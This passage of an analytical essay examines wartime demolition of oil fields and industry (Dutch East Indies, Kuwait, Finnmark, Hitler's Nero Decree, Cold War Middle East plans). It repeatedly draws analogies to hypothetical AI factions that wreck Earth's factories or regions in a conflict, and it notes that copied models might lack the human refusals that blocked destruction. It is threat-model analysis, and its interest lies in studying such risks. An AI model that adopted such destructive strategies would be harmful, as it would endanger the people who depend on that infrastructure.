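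The flood did hurt the Nationalists later. The historian Diana Lary, whose research Dutch draws on, found that anger at both the Japanese and the government made the flooded region a prime recruiting ground for the Communists. *A River Runs through It* (Edgerton-Tarpley, 2017) describes how even returning the river to its old bed became part of the civil war, because the Communists controlled much of that land and the people there opposed the plan. The Communists, a third side in the war of 1938, had taken the country by the end of 1949. Survivors of the flood could give their labour and loyalty to another army, so the Nationalists had some reason to care what they thought.

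## Oil fields wrecked in retreat: the Dutch East Indies in 1942 and Kuwait in 1991

In early 1942 the Dutch blew up oil wells and refineries in the East Indies, their colony in what is now Indonesia, as Japanese troops landed. In early 1991 Iraqi troops blew up most of Kuwait's oil wells as an American-led coalition drove them out. Unlike the Dutch, who wrecked their own industry in a war their allies could still win, Iraq wrecked a neighbour's industry in a war it had little hope of winning.

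Oil output is fairly easy to measure, so the two cases give clearer evidence on repair time than the Soviet mines and factories do.

### The oil Japan went to war for

Japan produced about 8,000 barrels of oil a day in the late 1930s, less than a tenth of what it used. According to *Oil & War*, a history of fuel in the Second World War, wells in California met 80% of Japan's needs in 1937. In July 1941 President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and American oil soon stopped arriving. Japan had begun that year with enough oil in stock for 16 to 24 months. It went to war in December largely to take the East Indies, which produced about 170,000 barrels a day.

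Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, recorded that at a White House meeting in July 1940 someone asked whether the Dutch wells could be disabled in advance, so that Japan would have no reason to attack. This denial would have been meant to prevent a war, but the Dutch would have lost their oil income while still at peace with Japan.

### Tarakan, Balikpapan and Palembang

Tarakan, a small island off Borneo, had about 700 wells, and its oil was so pure that ships could burn it unrefined. Crews began destroying the wells as soon as Dutch air patrols sighted the Japanese convoy in January 1942. About 1,400 defenders held off 6,600 attackers but lost the island on 12 January. United Press Association's *A Grave Loss*, a news report from later that month, claimed that the defenders had held on until the destruction was complete.

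Japanese troops killed 215 prisoners there, probably in revenge for two minesweepers that Dutch gunners had sunk after the island surrendered, not for the destruction of the wells.

At Balikpapan, a refinery port further south, the link between demolition and reprisal is much clearer. On 20 January, two captured Dutch captains sent ahead by the Japanese delivered an ultimatum that every Dutchman would die if the Dutch destroyed the oil installations. The Dutch commander, Cornelis van den Hoogenband, immediately ordered his demolition teams to start, and his troops escaped inland. A month later the Japanese took nearly 80 captives to the beach. They beheaded two officials, chased the rest into the sea and shot them one at a time over about two hours. Most of the dead were prisoners of war, but some were priests and hospital patients.

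The ultimatum had made the Dutch hurry. It may have failed partly because the commander and most of his men could escape, leaving others to be punished.

Palembang, on Sumatra, produced more than half of the colony's oil. Japan tried to take its two refineries by surprise on 14 February, dropping about 100 paratroopers at them and 260 near the airfield. The paratroopers captured the Pladjoe refinery almost without a fight, but Dutch and British reinforcements drove them out that afternoon. At the other refinery, Sungai Gerong, a Dutch platoon resisted long enough for crews to blow up much of the equipment. The next day the Allied commander ordered his forces to abandon southern Sumatra.

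*Biggest in History*, a newspaper report published that week, called the demolition at Palembang the greatest deliberate destruction the world had seen and the Soviet demolition of the Dnieper dam "a mere splash" by comparison. The Japanese also thought at first that the refineries were badly damaged, but when they looked more closely they found much less damage than they had feared, and the pipelines still worked. Reports from a retreating side are a poor guide to repair time, since it wants its enemy and its allies to believe it has done a thorough job.

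### How quickly the oil came back

The Japanese restarted work at all three sites within a few weeks, according to *The road to drain or gain* (van de Water, 2023), a study of Dutch business in Indonesia. They ordered local employees back to their jobs and briefly released Dutch and other Western engineers from internment. They also brought in 4,000 oil technicians, about 70% of Japan's skilled oil workers.

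Output in 1942 was still less than half the 1938 level. In 1943 it reached 6.5 million tons, or 90% of that level. Figures that American investigators compiled after the war show a slower recovery, partly because they measure it against 1940, when output was higher. They may also cover a slightly larger area.

| Year | Output (million barrels) | Share of 1940 output | Oil that reached Japan (million barrels) |
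|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 65.1 | 100% | – |
| 1942 | 25.9 | 40% | 10.5 |
| 1943 | 49.6 | 76% | 14.5 |
| 1944 | 36.9 | 57% | 5.0 |
| 1945 | 6.5 | 10% | almost none |

The shortfalls in 1942 and 1943 add up to about ten months of normal output on these figures, or a little over seven months on van de Water's. Demolition can't account for all of the lost output, because the fighting and the departure of Dutch staff would have disrupted production anyway.

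Refineries recovered more slowly than wells. At the end of 1943 the region was producing only 45% as much refined fuel as in 1940. An oil field keeps its oil when its wells are wrecked, and a crew with a rig can drill new ones. A refinery depends on large, specially made equipment, which Japan struggled to produce. Allied analysts had predicted this difference early in 1942. American and British planners faced the same difference when they prepared demolitions in Middle Eastern oil fields during the Cold War.

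Japan had also expected the demolitions. In the autumn of 1941 its planners forecast importing about 2 million barrels from the region in the first year of war, 13 million in the second and 28 million in the third. Actual imports were much higher than forecast in 1942 and slightly higher in 1943. The Dutch certainly deprived Japan of some oil, but they didn't upset its plan, which already allowed for wrecked fields. If an AI faction expected its rival to wreck Earth's factories, it could likewise bring repair machines and spare parts, and the demolition would then delay it less than the departing side had hoped.

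### Demolition or sunken tankers?

In the third year of the forecast, Japan expected 28 million barrels of oil and received 5 million. The East Indies produced 37 million barrels that year, but Japan could not get most of it home.

American submarines sank only about 9,000 tons of tankers in the first year of the war. Japan built tankers faster than it lost them, and its tanker fleet grew from 575,000 tons to 834,000 by November 1943. That autumn the US Navy made tankers the main target for its submarines, and monthly sinkings tripled. By the end of 1944 American forces had sunk two-thirds of the fleet. Oil deliveries to Japan fell from 1.75 million barrels in August 1943 to 300,000 in October 1944, and stopped by April 1945. Unable to ship their fuel, refineries in the East Indies burned some of it or pumped it back into the ground.

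Over the whole war, sinking tankers did far more than the demolitions to keep this oil from Japan. In 1944 Japan could not transport the oil it had, so undamaged wells would have made little difference. Output fell that year, probably mostly because of the blockade and Allied bombing.

The demolitions may have mattered more in 1942. Output that year was 39 million barrels below normal, almost as much as the 43 million barrels Japan held in reserve when the war began. Its admirals were already worrying about fuel use by the Battle of Midway in June. But Japan shipped home only 40% of the oil it produced in 1942, so it might not have been able to use all of the missing oil.

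The two kinds of damage also made each other worse. With refineries in the East Indies out of action, crude oil had to be shipped to Japan for refining, and some of the fuel then had to be shipped back to the fleet. Since it took roughly three barrels of crude to make one of refined fuel, every lost refinery meant more tankers at sea for submarines to sink. Allied bombers later made this worse by attacking the repaired refineries.

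American air planners had expected Japan's home refineries to be the weak point. They argued in *Requirements for Air Ascendancy* that Japan could get plenty of crude from the East Indies but had little spare refining capacity. From May 1945 American bombers destroyed about 85% of Japan's home refining capacity, but most of the plants were already idle because no crude was arriving.

A faction fighting for Earth might decide to attack the launch sites and spacecraft that carry Earth's products instead of the factories. That would work only if its rival needed to move heavy goods off the planet. Oil shipped overseas needs tankers, but a computer on Earth could design weapons or run a distant fleet and send the designs or orders by radio.

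### Kuwait: a plan from the first month

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. By 31 August, an Iraqi engineering commander was sending his subordinates a plan to sabotage oil wells, according to captured orders that the US Department of Defense (1995) published in translation. They were to pack explosives at each well, install two separate means of ignition, inspect the charges daily and rehearse without the detonators. When the order came, they were to start with the wells closest to the enemy and work back in the direction of their retreat.

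After an inspection in late October, another officer reported that his unit had prepared 42 wells and two gathering centres, where the oil from several wells is collected. He had enough explosives left for more than a hundred other wells. He also mentioned a presidential order to leave the "towers" alone, which may mean that Iraq still hoped to use or remove some of the equipment. In December Iraqi troops tested their methods on six mock wellheads. This supports the finding of *Planning to rescue Kuwait's oil wells*, a study based partly on Iraqi documents, that the sabotage was not a last-minute act. *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma’arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008), a study of captured records, gives the operation's Iraqi name as the "Tariq Project".

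The first Kuwaiti wells burned on 16 January 1991, as coalition bombing began. By 22 February, two days before the ground attack, at least 150 were burning, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Iraqi troops set fire to most of the rest over the next few days.

Estimates of the number of burning wells in Kuwait range from 605 to 732, with the higher figure coming from the US Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events*. One field-by-field count of 854 wells found 605 on fire, 46 gushing oil without burning, 108 damaged in other ways and 95 intact. At their peak the fires consumed 4 to 6 million barrels a day, two or three times Kuwait's prewar output.

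By the time crews capped the last well, on 6 November 1991, Kuwait had lost more than a billion barrels of oil. That was about 16 months of pre-war production but no more than 2% of the oil in the ground. An AI faction that wrecked mines on Earth would likewise leave most of the metal for its rival to dig up.

Coalition bombers caused some of the damage, destroying 34 wells and 13 of 18 gathering stations in January while attacking Iraqi positions in the oil fields.

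Kuwait's oil output took longer to recover than the fires took to put out. The country produced about 1.8 million barrels a day in 1989. It averaged about 0.2 million in 1991 and just over 1 million in 1992, and passed the 1989 level in 1993. Counting from the end of the war, it lost the equivalent of roughly 14 months of normal output.

That is more than Japan lost in the East Indies, even though Kuwait had peace, money and the help of specialist firms from abroad. The Iraqis wrecked the fields more thoroughly because they held them for almost seven months and nobody could stop them preparing charges on every major field, whereas the Dutch had to finish their demolitions while Japanese troops were landing. The fires added to the delay, because crews had to put out a well before they could repair it. Lakes of spilled oil, some of them burning, also got in their way.

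### Why Iraq did it

Iraq never explained the sabotage. The US Department of Defense's chronology lists several possible reasons, and more than one may be true.

Iraqi generals believed that smoke would hinder air attacks and hide their troops, and that the heat and debris would block the coalition's army. The timing partly fits this, since few wells burned during the bombing campaign and hundreds burned during the ground war. But it fits equally well with Iraq burning the wells simply because it was retreating. Iraq did use oil for defence elsewhere, filling trenches with it along Kuwait's southern border, but the trenches had little effect on the outcome.

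American officials argued after the war that troops who wanted only smoke could have opened the valves and lit the oil. Blowing up the wellheads made the fires much harder to stop. The officials also said that if Iraq had wanted a smokescreen, it would have lit its own wells in the Rumaila oil field, which crosses the Iraq-Kuwait border.

Another possible motive was money. Kuwait favoured low oil prices because it had a large income from investments, while Iraq depended on oil sales and wanted higher prices. Putting a competitor out of business for two years might have helped Iraq, but this does not show that anyone in Baghdad decided on the sabotage for that reason. Iraq was also under a United Nations embargo and did not resume large-scale exports until the end of 1996, after Kuwait had recovered, though Saddam Hussein may have expected the embargo to end much sooner.

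The evidence fits punishment best. According to Vice, Saddam had sworn to burn Kuwait if anyone drove him out of it. His engineers were wiring wells that same August, before there was a battlefield to cover with smoke. This looks like a deterrent threat that failed, since the coalition knew of the danger and attacked anyway. Carrying it out could no longer save Iraq's position in Kuwait. It could only have made Saddam's future threats more believable or hurt Kuwait out of spite, a motive that AI factions may or may not have.

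President George H. W. Bush warned Iraq in a letter that it would pay a terrible price if it destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq's foreign minister read the letter in January 1991 but refused to accept it. The warning failed, as the ultimatum at Balikpapan had. In both cases the attacker was already coming, so the defenders could not have prevented the attack by leaving the oil alone.

An American list of Iraqi war crimes, printed in *Use of Force and Arms Control* (2005), includes the sabotage as wanton and unnecessary destruction. The relevant rule, from the Hague Regulations, forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the needs of war make it imperative. American officials were hardly neutral judges, but the rule and the denial gain depend on roughly the same question, whether the destruction would help to win the war.

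### What the lost months bought

The Dutch demolitions deprived Japan of at most seven to ten months of normal output, and probably less, since the fighting and the loss of staff account for part of the shortfall. Most of the shortfall came in 1942, about three years before the war ended. The Dutch had lost the colony, but they had powerful allies, and Japan's navy and air force lacked oil more than anything else. The demolitions therefore probably helped the Allies by denying Japan oil, though the effect was small compared with that of sinking tankers.

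The Dutch also lost heavily, since they were destroying plants they hoped to get back. The Japanese wrecked Balikpapan's refinery again in 1945 as they were losing the war. Royal Dutch Shell, the main owner of the colony's oil industry, regained its sites in Borneo by the end of that year and some of its sites in Sumatra in 1946. By then Indonesia had declared independence.

Kuwait lost about 14 months of oil output to Iraq's sabotage, almost all of it after the war. The coalition stopped fighting on 28 February, four days after its ground attack began, and it had Saudi oil, so the result would have been the same even if repairs had taken ten years. The sabotage could have helped Iraq militarily only by creating smoke and obstacles during those few days, and these did not prevent its defeat.

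Iraq survived its defeat and had to pay for destroying Kuwait's wells. A United Nations commission awarded Kuwait's state oil company $14.7 billion for the damage, and Iraq finished paying compensation for the war only in 2022. The prospect of such a debt might restrain an AI faction that expected to survive its defeat with something the winner could take, but it would not restrain one that expected the winner to destroy it.

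## Germany's demolition orders in Norway and at home, 1944 to 1945

In the last seven months of the war in Europe, Adolf Hitler ordered his forces to devastate the far north of Norway, and then Germany itself. German troops carried out the first order almost completely, but officials, officers and factory managers blocked much of the second. Germany was close to total defeat, as Iraq was in Kuwait, and neither order could have won the war. The orders differed in whose homes and factories they covered and who had to carry them out.

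### Finnmark, autumn 1944

Germany had occupied Finnmark, Norway's north-eastern county, since 1940. In September 1944 Finland, which had fought beside Germany against the Soviet Union, made peace and told German troops to leave. General Lothar Rendulic had to bring more than 200,000 soldiers out of the Arctic, some over about 1,000 km of poor roads. In mid-October Berlin recalled his four best divisions. The Red Army crossed into Norway on 18 October and took the border town of Kirkenes a week later, according to Barents Observer's *Scorching and liberation of Finnmark, a short introduction* (2014).

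The Germans planned to fall back to a new line at the Lyngen fjord, taking the population with them and destroying everything they left. *Brent jord* (Buck, Markussen and colleagues, 2022), a Norwegian study of the burning and its political effects, describes how most people refused to go. On 28 October Alfred Jodl, who ran operations at Hitler's headquarters, sent Rendulic a harsher order to remove everyone east of Lyngen by force and burn or destroy every home.

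Jodl's teletype, printed in the International Military Tribunal's *Evidentiary Documents* (1945), gives a military reason for destroying houses. With shelter and local guides, Soviet troops could follow the retreat through the winter and soon appear in front of the Lyngen line. Without houses, Norwegians would also find it hard to form guerrilla bands. Heated houses were useful to an army in the Arctic winter, and no army could have replaced thousands of them before spring.

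Jodl's order was partly political, however. Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner who governed Norway, had proposed the forced evacuation. Rendulic agreed in court that Terboven's pressure may have helped bring about the order, according to testimony published by Harvard Law School's Nuremberg Trials Project.

The Germans burned about 11,000 homes, 4,700 barns, 230 industrial sites, 106 schools, 21 hospitals and 27 churches across northern Norway, according to a museum in Hammerfest cited by NewsInEnglish.no. They also wrecked roads, bridges, boats and telegraph lines. The order covered more than 70,000 people, according to Oslo's Norsk Folkemuseum. About 50,000 went south. Another 25,000 or so hid and spent the winter in places such as turf huts and caves, according to DigitaltMuseum's *Ødeleggelser i Kamøyvær etter brenningen høsten 1944*.

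The Red Army stopped at the Tana river on 7 or 8 November, on orders from Moscow, and did not follow the Germans to Lyngen. Buck and colleagues point out that this gave the Germans more time. The Germans had to leave the eastern towns, which Soviet bombers had already hit hard, before they could finish destroying them. They had time to burn the western towns completely, so the destruction was most thorough in places the Soviets never tried to reach.

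Destroying industry to deny it to a rival helps only if the rival would otherwise take it. In the worked example, with 10 units of strength against 30, destroying the contested industry raised the retreating side's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points. If there was only a one in ten chance that the rival would take the industry, the average gain would be less than 1 point, and a demolition that used up a tenth of the retreating side's strength would do more harm than good. That demolition would be worthwhile only if the rival had at least a 23% chance of taking the industry.

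An AI faction driven off Earth would face the same uncertainty. Its rival might prefer to build in space and leave Earth's factories idle, and the faction would lose its means of finding out as it lost its last sites.

### The Rendulic ruling

An American military court at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in 1947 and 1948, mainly for killing hostages in the Balkans. The charges against him included the wanton destruction of Finnmark, which he defended as a military necessity.

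The prosecutors argued in their closing statement, recorded in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7*, that the Soviets had too few troops and too long a supply line to invade further, and that Rendulic knew this from spies, intercepted radio messages and reconnaissance flights. The region had only one main north-south road, but his men destroyed buildings up to 40 miles on either side of it. Ferdinand Jodl, one of his corps commanders, testified that the demolition order was so plainly unnecessary that he would resign before carrying it out again.

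The prosecutors also said that the main Soviet force had halted around 21 October, a week before the order. That is hard to reconcile with the Soviet capture of Kirkenes on 25 October or the halt at the Tana in November. The Soviets were probably still advancing when Rendulic received the order. The case against him is stronger for the following weeks and months, when the Germans continued the demolitions after the advance had stopped.

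The judges agreed that in hindsight the danger "did not actually exist", according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). They still acquitted Rendulic on this charge because they thought he could honestly have believed the destruction was urgently necessary. Capable Soviet troops were pursuing him, with two or three land routes open to them and ships that could land men behind his lines. Cold and short days made it almost impossible to learn their plans from the air. His men had also dug gun positions and foxholes, which suggested that he did expect an attack. He went to prison on other charges.

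In May 1947 Rendulic had admitted to Norwegian interrogators that the destruction did not appear necessary and could partly have been avoided. The prosecution never submitted the interrogators' report, so the judges lacked the most direct evidence when they decided whether he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary.

The International Military Tribunal (1946), a different court at Nuremberg, had already counted the same order against Alfred Jodl. He said he had opposed it and that the troops had not fully carried it out. The tribunal rejected his defence that he was following orders and convicted him on all four counts. His other crimes were so extensive that the verdict does not show whether burning Finnmark would have been enough to convict him.

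### The law today

The court judged Rendulic under the Hague rule against needless destruction of enemy property, which also covered Kuwait's oil wells. American military lawyers still use his case to argue that courts should judge a commander by what he knew at the time. That standard gives considerable latitude to a retreating side, which usually has incomplete information about its enemy.

The law on food and water is now stricter. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. Article 54 bars parties to a war, whatever their motive, from attacking, destroying, removing or disabling things that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock, food stores and drinking-water works, in order to deny the food or water to civilians or the enemy.

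There are two exceptions for things the enemy uses. The first covers supplies that feed only its armed forces. The second covers things that directly support military action, such as a field of tall wheat that hides troops, unless destroying them would be expected to starve civilians or force them to leave.

Article 54 has a further exception for scorched earth. A state defending its own national territory against invasion may depart from the ban, but only in the part it still controls and only where imperative military necessity requires it. An invader or occupier cannot use this exception.

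Under these rules, the exception for defenders would not have allowed the Germans to destroy Finnmark's food stores, barns and fishing boats, because Norway was not their country. It is less clear whether the rules would have protected homes, because Article 54 does not list them but its list gives only examples. China in 1938 and the Soviet Union in 1941 could have invoked the exception because they were defending their own land, but they would have had to show that each act was imperative. The United States and several other military powers have not ratified the protocol.

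An AI faction would have no national territory, so the exception wouldn't apply to it. But the ban might not restrain it, because the faction would have a practical reason to obey the law only if it relied on people who cared about the law or thought someone could punish it afterwards.

### Hitler's decree of 19 March 1945

The second German order applied to Germany's own territory during an invasion, the situation the modern exception describes. By mid-March 1945 the western Allies had reached the Rhine and the Red Army was on the Oder, about 60 km from Berlin.

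In *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, which German History in Documents and Images publishes in English, Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany, and of anything else the enemy might use to go on fighting, "either now or later". He made the army responsible for military objects, including transport and communications, and the Gauleiters, the Nazi party's regional leaders, responsible for industry, supplies and other valuable property. He declared any contrary orders void.

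Hitler also rejected the idea of disabling installations so that Germany could restart them after winning them back. The retreating enemy, he said, would leave only scorched earth anyway. He was rejecting a proposal from Albert Speer, his armaments minister. *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Tooze's economic history of Nazi Germany, recounts that Speer visited the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in early March and then advised Hitler to paralyse factories in the west without permanently destroying them. Paralysing a factory can keep it from the enemy for weeks or months, and the owner loses much less if it ever gets the factory back.

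Hitler's military reason was weak compared with those in the earlier cases. Germany had almost nothing left elsewhere to fight with, and destruction cannot help a wholly beaten side win. The Allied armies drew their supplies from industries in America, Britain and the Soviet Union. Bombing had cut the Ruhr off from the rest of the country by November 1944, and by January a lack of ore had reduced its steel output by two-thirds. The war in Europe ended seven weeks after the decree, too soon for the Allies to use captured factories to fight it.

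Speer recorded a different reason in a letter to Hitler dated 29 March. He wrote that Hitler had told him on the evening of 18 March that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too. According to the letter, Hitler said there was no need to preserve even what Germans would require for a primitive existence, because they had proved the weaker people and the future belonged to the stronger nation in the east. He also said that the best Germans were dead and that those who remained were worth less.

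Speer is the only witness to the remarks quoted in his letter, and he allowed that he might have misunderstood them. But the letter is better evidence than his memoirs because he wrote it to Hitler himself, eleven days after the conversation. *German History in Documents and Images* concludes that Hitler meant to punish Germans for their defeat. The historian Ulrich Schlie blames fanaticism, a loss of touch with reality and Hitler's habit of equating his own fate with Germany's, according to CASSIS's *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945* (2025), a summary published by the University of Bonn.

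Neither explanation is quite spite towards a rival, because Germans would have suffered most. The closest equivalent among AIs would be a faction that placed no value on Earth once it could no longer rule there. Such a faction might destroy the planet even if it gained nothing by keeping Earth from a rival.

### How the order failed

Speer persuaded Hitler to put Speer's ministry in charge of carrying out the decree. Hitler amended it on 30 March and again on 7 April, allowing the ministry to cripple industrial plants instead of demolishing them. According to *Nazi Minister to Quash Hitler's "Nero Order"*, an article on a popular history website, Speer also urged generals and party officials to evade the decree, and Germany lacked the means to carry it out in full.

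Factory managers had their own reasons to obstruct the demolitions. Speer's main partners in the Ruhr were two steel executives, Albert Vögler and Walter Rohland, who ran an emergency staff there. German companies had been preparing for the end of the war for some time. *Der Zusammenbruch des Deutschen Reiches 1945* (Echternkamp, Kunz and colleagues, 2008), a volume of the German military's official history of the war, covers these preparations in part of a chapter, including efforts to keep core staff and infrastructure intact. A firm that had moved its money into machinery and raw materials, as many did when the currency began to fail, would have lost its savings by blowing up its plant.

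Some party officials also opposed demolitions. Karl Kaufmann, the Gauleiter of Hamburg, was against blowing up the port and helped to surrender the city without a fight on 3 May.

The army was more willing to carry out demolitions. Retreating troops kept blowing up bridges because a destroyed bridge could protect them that same day, but they had much less to gain from destroying a power station or a steelworks.

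### How far to trust Speer

Much of the popular story of the obstruction came from Speer. At his trial in 1946, the judges accepted that he had sabotaged the scorched-earth programme "at considerable personal risk", in a passage reproduced on PHDN, a French history website. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison, while many of his fellow defendants were hanged. His memoirs later made the story famous, and many West Germans believed that he had saved the factories behind their postwar recovery.

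Historians now trust Speer less, because he was trying to prolong the fighting in the same week that he was trying to save factories. *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) drew attention to a forgotten memorandum that he wrote on 18 March, the day before the decree. According to Tooze, Speer proposed in it massing every available soldier on the two rivers and defending the land between them to the last man. He thought arms production could last another eight weeks, and that a few weeks of dogged defence might win the enemy's respect and a better end to the war.

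Echternkamp and colleagues put a question mark after "saviour" in a heading about Speer, and discuss his fight against the decree alongside the struggle to succeed Hitler. If Speer hoped to help govern Germany after the war, he had a reason to preserve its factories.

The obstruction was therefore real, but Speer's share of it is uncertain. If he did less than he claimed, managers, officers and local officials probably did more, or the decree was already failing because Germany was collapsing.

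### Who had to do the burning

In Finnmark, German soldiers burned towns in a foreign country they were about to leave. The Iraqi troops who wrecked Kuwait's oil wells were also leaving a foreign country. Finnmark's residents resisted, but they had no control over the demolition crews. In his teletype, Jodl gave their refusal to leave as the reason for using force. Thousands of people returned in the summer of 1945, although the Norwegian government had forbidden it, and most of the destroyed settlements were rebuilt.

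Carrying out the German decree required the help of people who would have to live in the ruins. Charges had to be laid in each power station, waterworks and factory, and the people who knew these places best depended on them for work, heat and food. By March most of them could see that Hitler would soon be unable to punish them, but the danger was still serious because SS and army squads were hanging people for surrendering villages.

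The decree probably failed for other reasons too. The front was moving fast, communications were breaking down, and explosives and transport were short. Nobody has measured how much each mattered.

The Netherlands is a counterexample. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who governed it for Germany, was "largely successful" in preventing the army from carrying out a scorched-earth policy there, according to the judgment on him reproduced by PHDN. He did this even though he would not have had to live in the ruins. He may have been thinking of his own future, since in April 1945 he was negotiating with the Allies over food for the starving Dutch. The court still sentenced him to death for other crimes. People can obstruct a demolition order for many reasons, but they need some power over how it is carried out.

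A faction of AI systems might lack this check. If its members all shared the same goals and did not depend on Earth, none would have the German managers' motives. Copies of a single model might also tend to make the same decision, so if one agreed to destroy a site, the others probably would too. This is an inference from the German case, and nobody has observed AI systems in such a position.

If a faction still needed people to run its power stations or guard its warehouses, those people could refuse to wreck them or do the job badly. This would offer little protection if machines could do the demolition themselves, just as the people of Finnmark had no say over the soldiers. Some AIs in the faction might also expect to remain on Earth under the winner, or care about the people there, and they could stall the order by taking charge of it, as Speer did.

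How much refusals would save also depends on how the destruction works. If demolition needed a separate act at each of 100 sites, and half the crews refused, 50 sites would survive. But if one device could ruin everything, and any of ten crews could set it off, refusals would protect much less. With each crew having an independent 50% chance of refusing, there would be about a 99.9% chance that at least one obeyed.

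Speed would make refusal even harder. Stalling saved German factories partly because the war had only seven weeks left. If an AI faction could finish its demolitions in hours, an unwilling member would have very little time to delay them.

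## Plans to wreck an ally's industry: Middle East oil and Taiwan's chip factories

Factory managers in Germany could obstruct Hitler's demolition order because they knew about it and ran the machinery. In 1949 the United States adopted a secret plan to wreck Saudi Arabia's oil industry if the Soviet army invaded, but the Saudi government neither knew about the plan nor ran the oil facilities. Britain made similar plans for Iran and Iraq. In 2021 two American scholars proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded.

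Nobody has carried out either idea, so they provide no evidence of how long repairs would take. In both, an outside power considered helping to destroy an industry that other people depended on for their living. The Americans and British meant to wreck the oil industry only if they were about to lose it, and they hid their plans from the countries concerned. The Taiwan proposal, by contrast, is a deterrent threat, so it can work only if China knows about it.

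### Wells, refineries and fuel stores

By August 1948 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded that the Allies could not expect to hold the Middle East's oil against a determined Soviet attack. This conclusion appears in *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948), a staff paper for the National Security Council, which advises the president on security.

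The staff treated the surface equipment separately from the wells. With people and explosives already in place, crews could destroy the refineries, pipelines and storage tanks within a few hours, and the Soviets could not use the oil without that equipment. Plugging the wells would take 30 to 60 days. A crew had to move a derrick over each well and set a concrete block inside it. The well would never produce again, but the block would keep the oil and gas underground until someone drilled a new well.

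Plugging the wells would therefore do little to keep oil from the Soviets in the first months. The staff wanted it mainly because a retreating Soviet army might set fire to open wells and drain the reserves, much as Iraq did in Kuwait four decades later.

President Truman approved a revised policy, NSC 26/2, in January 1949. The National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948) allowed officials to order demolition only as a last resort. The oil companies would store explosives in the fields beforehand, in quantities too small to arouse suspicion.

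By 1952 the United States had taken responsibility for plans to wreck the oil industry in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, and Britain had done the same for Iran and Iraq. American and British officials compared their plans in London that September, and the minutes are in the National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953).

| | American plans for the Gulf | British plans for Iraq |
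|---|---|---|
| Who would do the work | Oil company employees who volunteered on the day | Army engineers, with some company volunteers |
| What they would destroy | Selected equipment, enough to stop production for 6 to 12 months | All the main fuel stocks, refineries, pumps and power plants |
| Wells | Plug as many as possible | Leave open |
| Time for surface demolition | One to two days | One day, with the most vital parts in 6 hours |
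| Rebuilding afterwards | Planned for | Not planned for |

The Americans expected to recapture the region and wanted an industry they could repair. The British did not plan for repairs because they thought the Soviets would finish the destruction before leaving Iraq. Hitler gave a similar reason in March 1945 for refusing to spare German factories, but the British had better grounds for it, since German troops had wrecked the Dnieper dam and the Donbas mines as they retreated from the Soviet Union.

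The British also saw little point in plugging Iraq's wells unless they destroyed the drilling rigs too. Even then, the Soviets could bring rigs from Iran and drill new wells into the same oil. Diverting people and troops to the job would have weakened the defence of the eastern Mediterranean, where British commanders expected the main battle, and they decided the wells did not justify it.

### Radiation and nuclear bombs

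Truman's policy also required the secretary of state to study "radiological measures" for denying the oil fields to an enemy. *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (Everly and Crumpley, 1996), the newspaper investigation that first revealed the plan, describes weapons that would have scattered radioactive pellets over the ground. Depending on the material, the radiation might have kept people away for days or years while leaving the oil and machinery intact. The US Army began testing such weapons in Utah in October 1949. Crews could not handle the pellets without being exposed to radiation, and gusts of wind spread the pellets unevenly. The idea seems to have gone no further. Parker Hart, the American consul who supervised the plan in Saudi Arabia until 1951, told the reporters he had never heard the term.

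The nuclear option came later and lasted longer. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, and the British employees who were supposed to guide the demolition teams left the huge refinery at Abadan. British planners decided that ground troops could not destroy the refinery without them, and turned to bombing. In 1952 they told the Americans that an attack on Abadan would almost certainly kill a great many people, and that Iran might be neutral at the time. They asked the United States to accept a share of the responsibility in advance. The State Department replied that a formal agreement was unnecessary, because all the Allies would share responsibility in a war.

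In 1955 and 1956 the British considered using nuclear weapons on Iran's oil industry, or asking the Americans to do so, because they did not have enough aircraft to destroy it with ordinary bombs. They never settled the question, according to the news site IranWire, which interviewed Steve Everly, the reporter who found the British papers. Minutes of Britain's Chiefs of Staff Committee from 1956 show that officials wanted to avoid using nuclear bombs if they could. They noted that more Americans were working in Iran and American influence was growing, so demolition on the ground was becoming a realistic alternative.

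The British had moved to more destructive methods as they lost access to the refinery, and back towards explosives when it seemed they might regain it. An AI faction that had lost its last robots on Earth but still had weapons in space could face the same pressure. It could not shut down a particular factory or remove a key part, so it might destroy the surrounding region instead.

### Keeping the secret from the owners

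The American staff had noted in 1948 that the United States had no right under international law to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy its natural resources without its consent, but they left the secretary of state to decide whether to tell King Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia about the plan. According to the National Security Archive's *British Plans Envisioned Using Nuclear Weapons as an Option*, the American and British governments apparently never told their allies in the region.

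The British explained the reason at the talks in 1952. They had promised to defend the Middle East, and Arab governments would not cooperate if they learned that Britain was planning for their defeat. American officials had worried about this as early as 1950. At one meeting, attended by General Omar Bradley of the Joint Chiefs, they concluded that there was serious doubt about whether to proceed at all. A State Department analysis from that November also pointed out that the United States would have to work with the same peoples after the war.

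The secrecy made the plans harder to prepare. Saudi oil belonged in practice to the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, a partnership of four American firms. Aramco feared that a leak would cost it the concession, the Saudi government's permission to extract the oil. None of the four oil companies involved in the American plans would accept responsibility for the demolitions, and they said they had no right to order employees to take part. Officials therefore decided to ask for volunteers on the day of the demolitions. Aramco thought it could do the work in 48 hours, including 24 hours to explain the job to the volunteers.

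The companies also wanted legal protection. The two governments discussed preparing letters that officials would hand over only when they ordered the destruction. The letters would state that the governments were requisitioning the property to destroy it, that the employees were acting as individuals, and that the governments intended to seek the local ruler's approval, though by then his refusal would have little effect.

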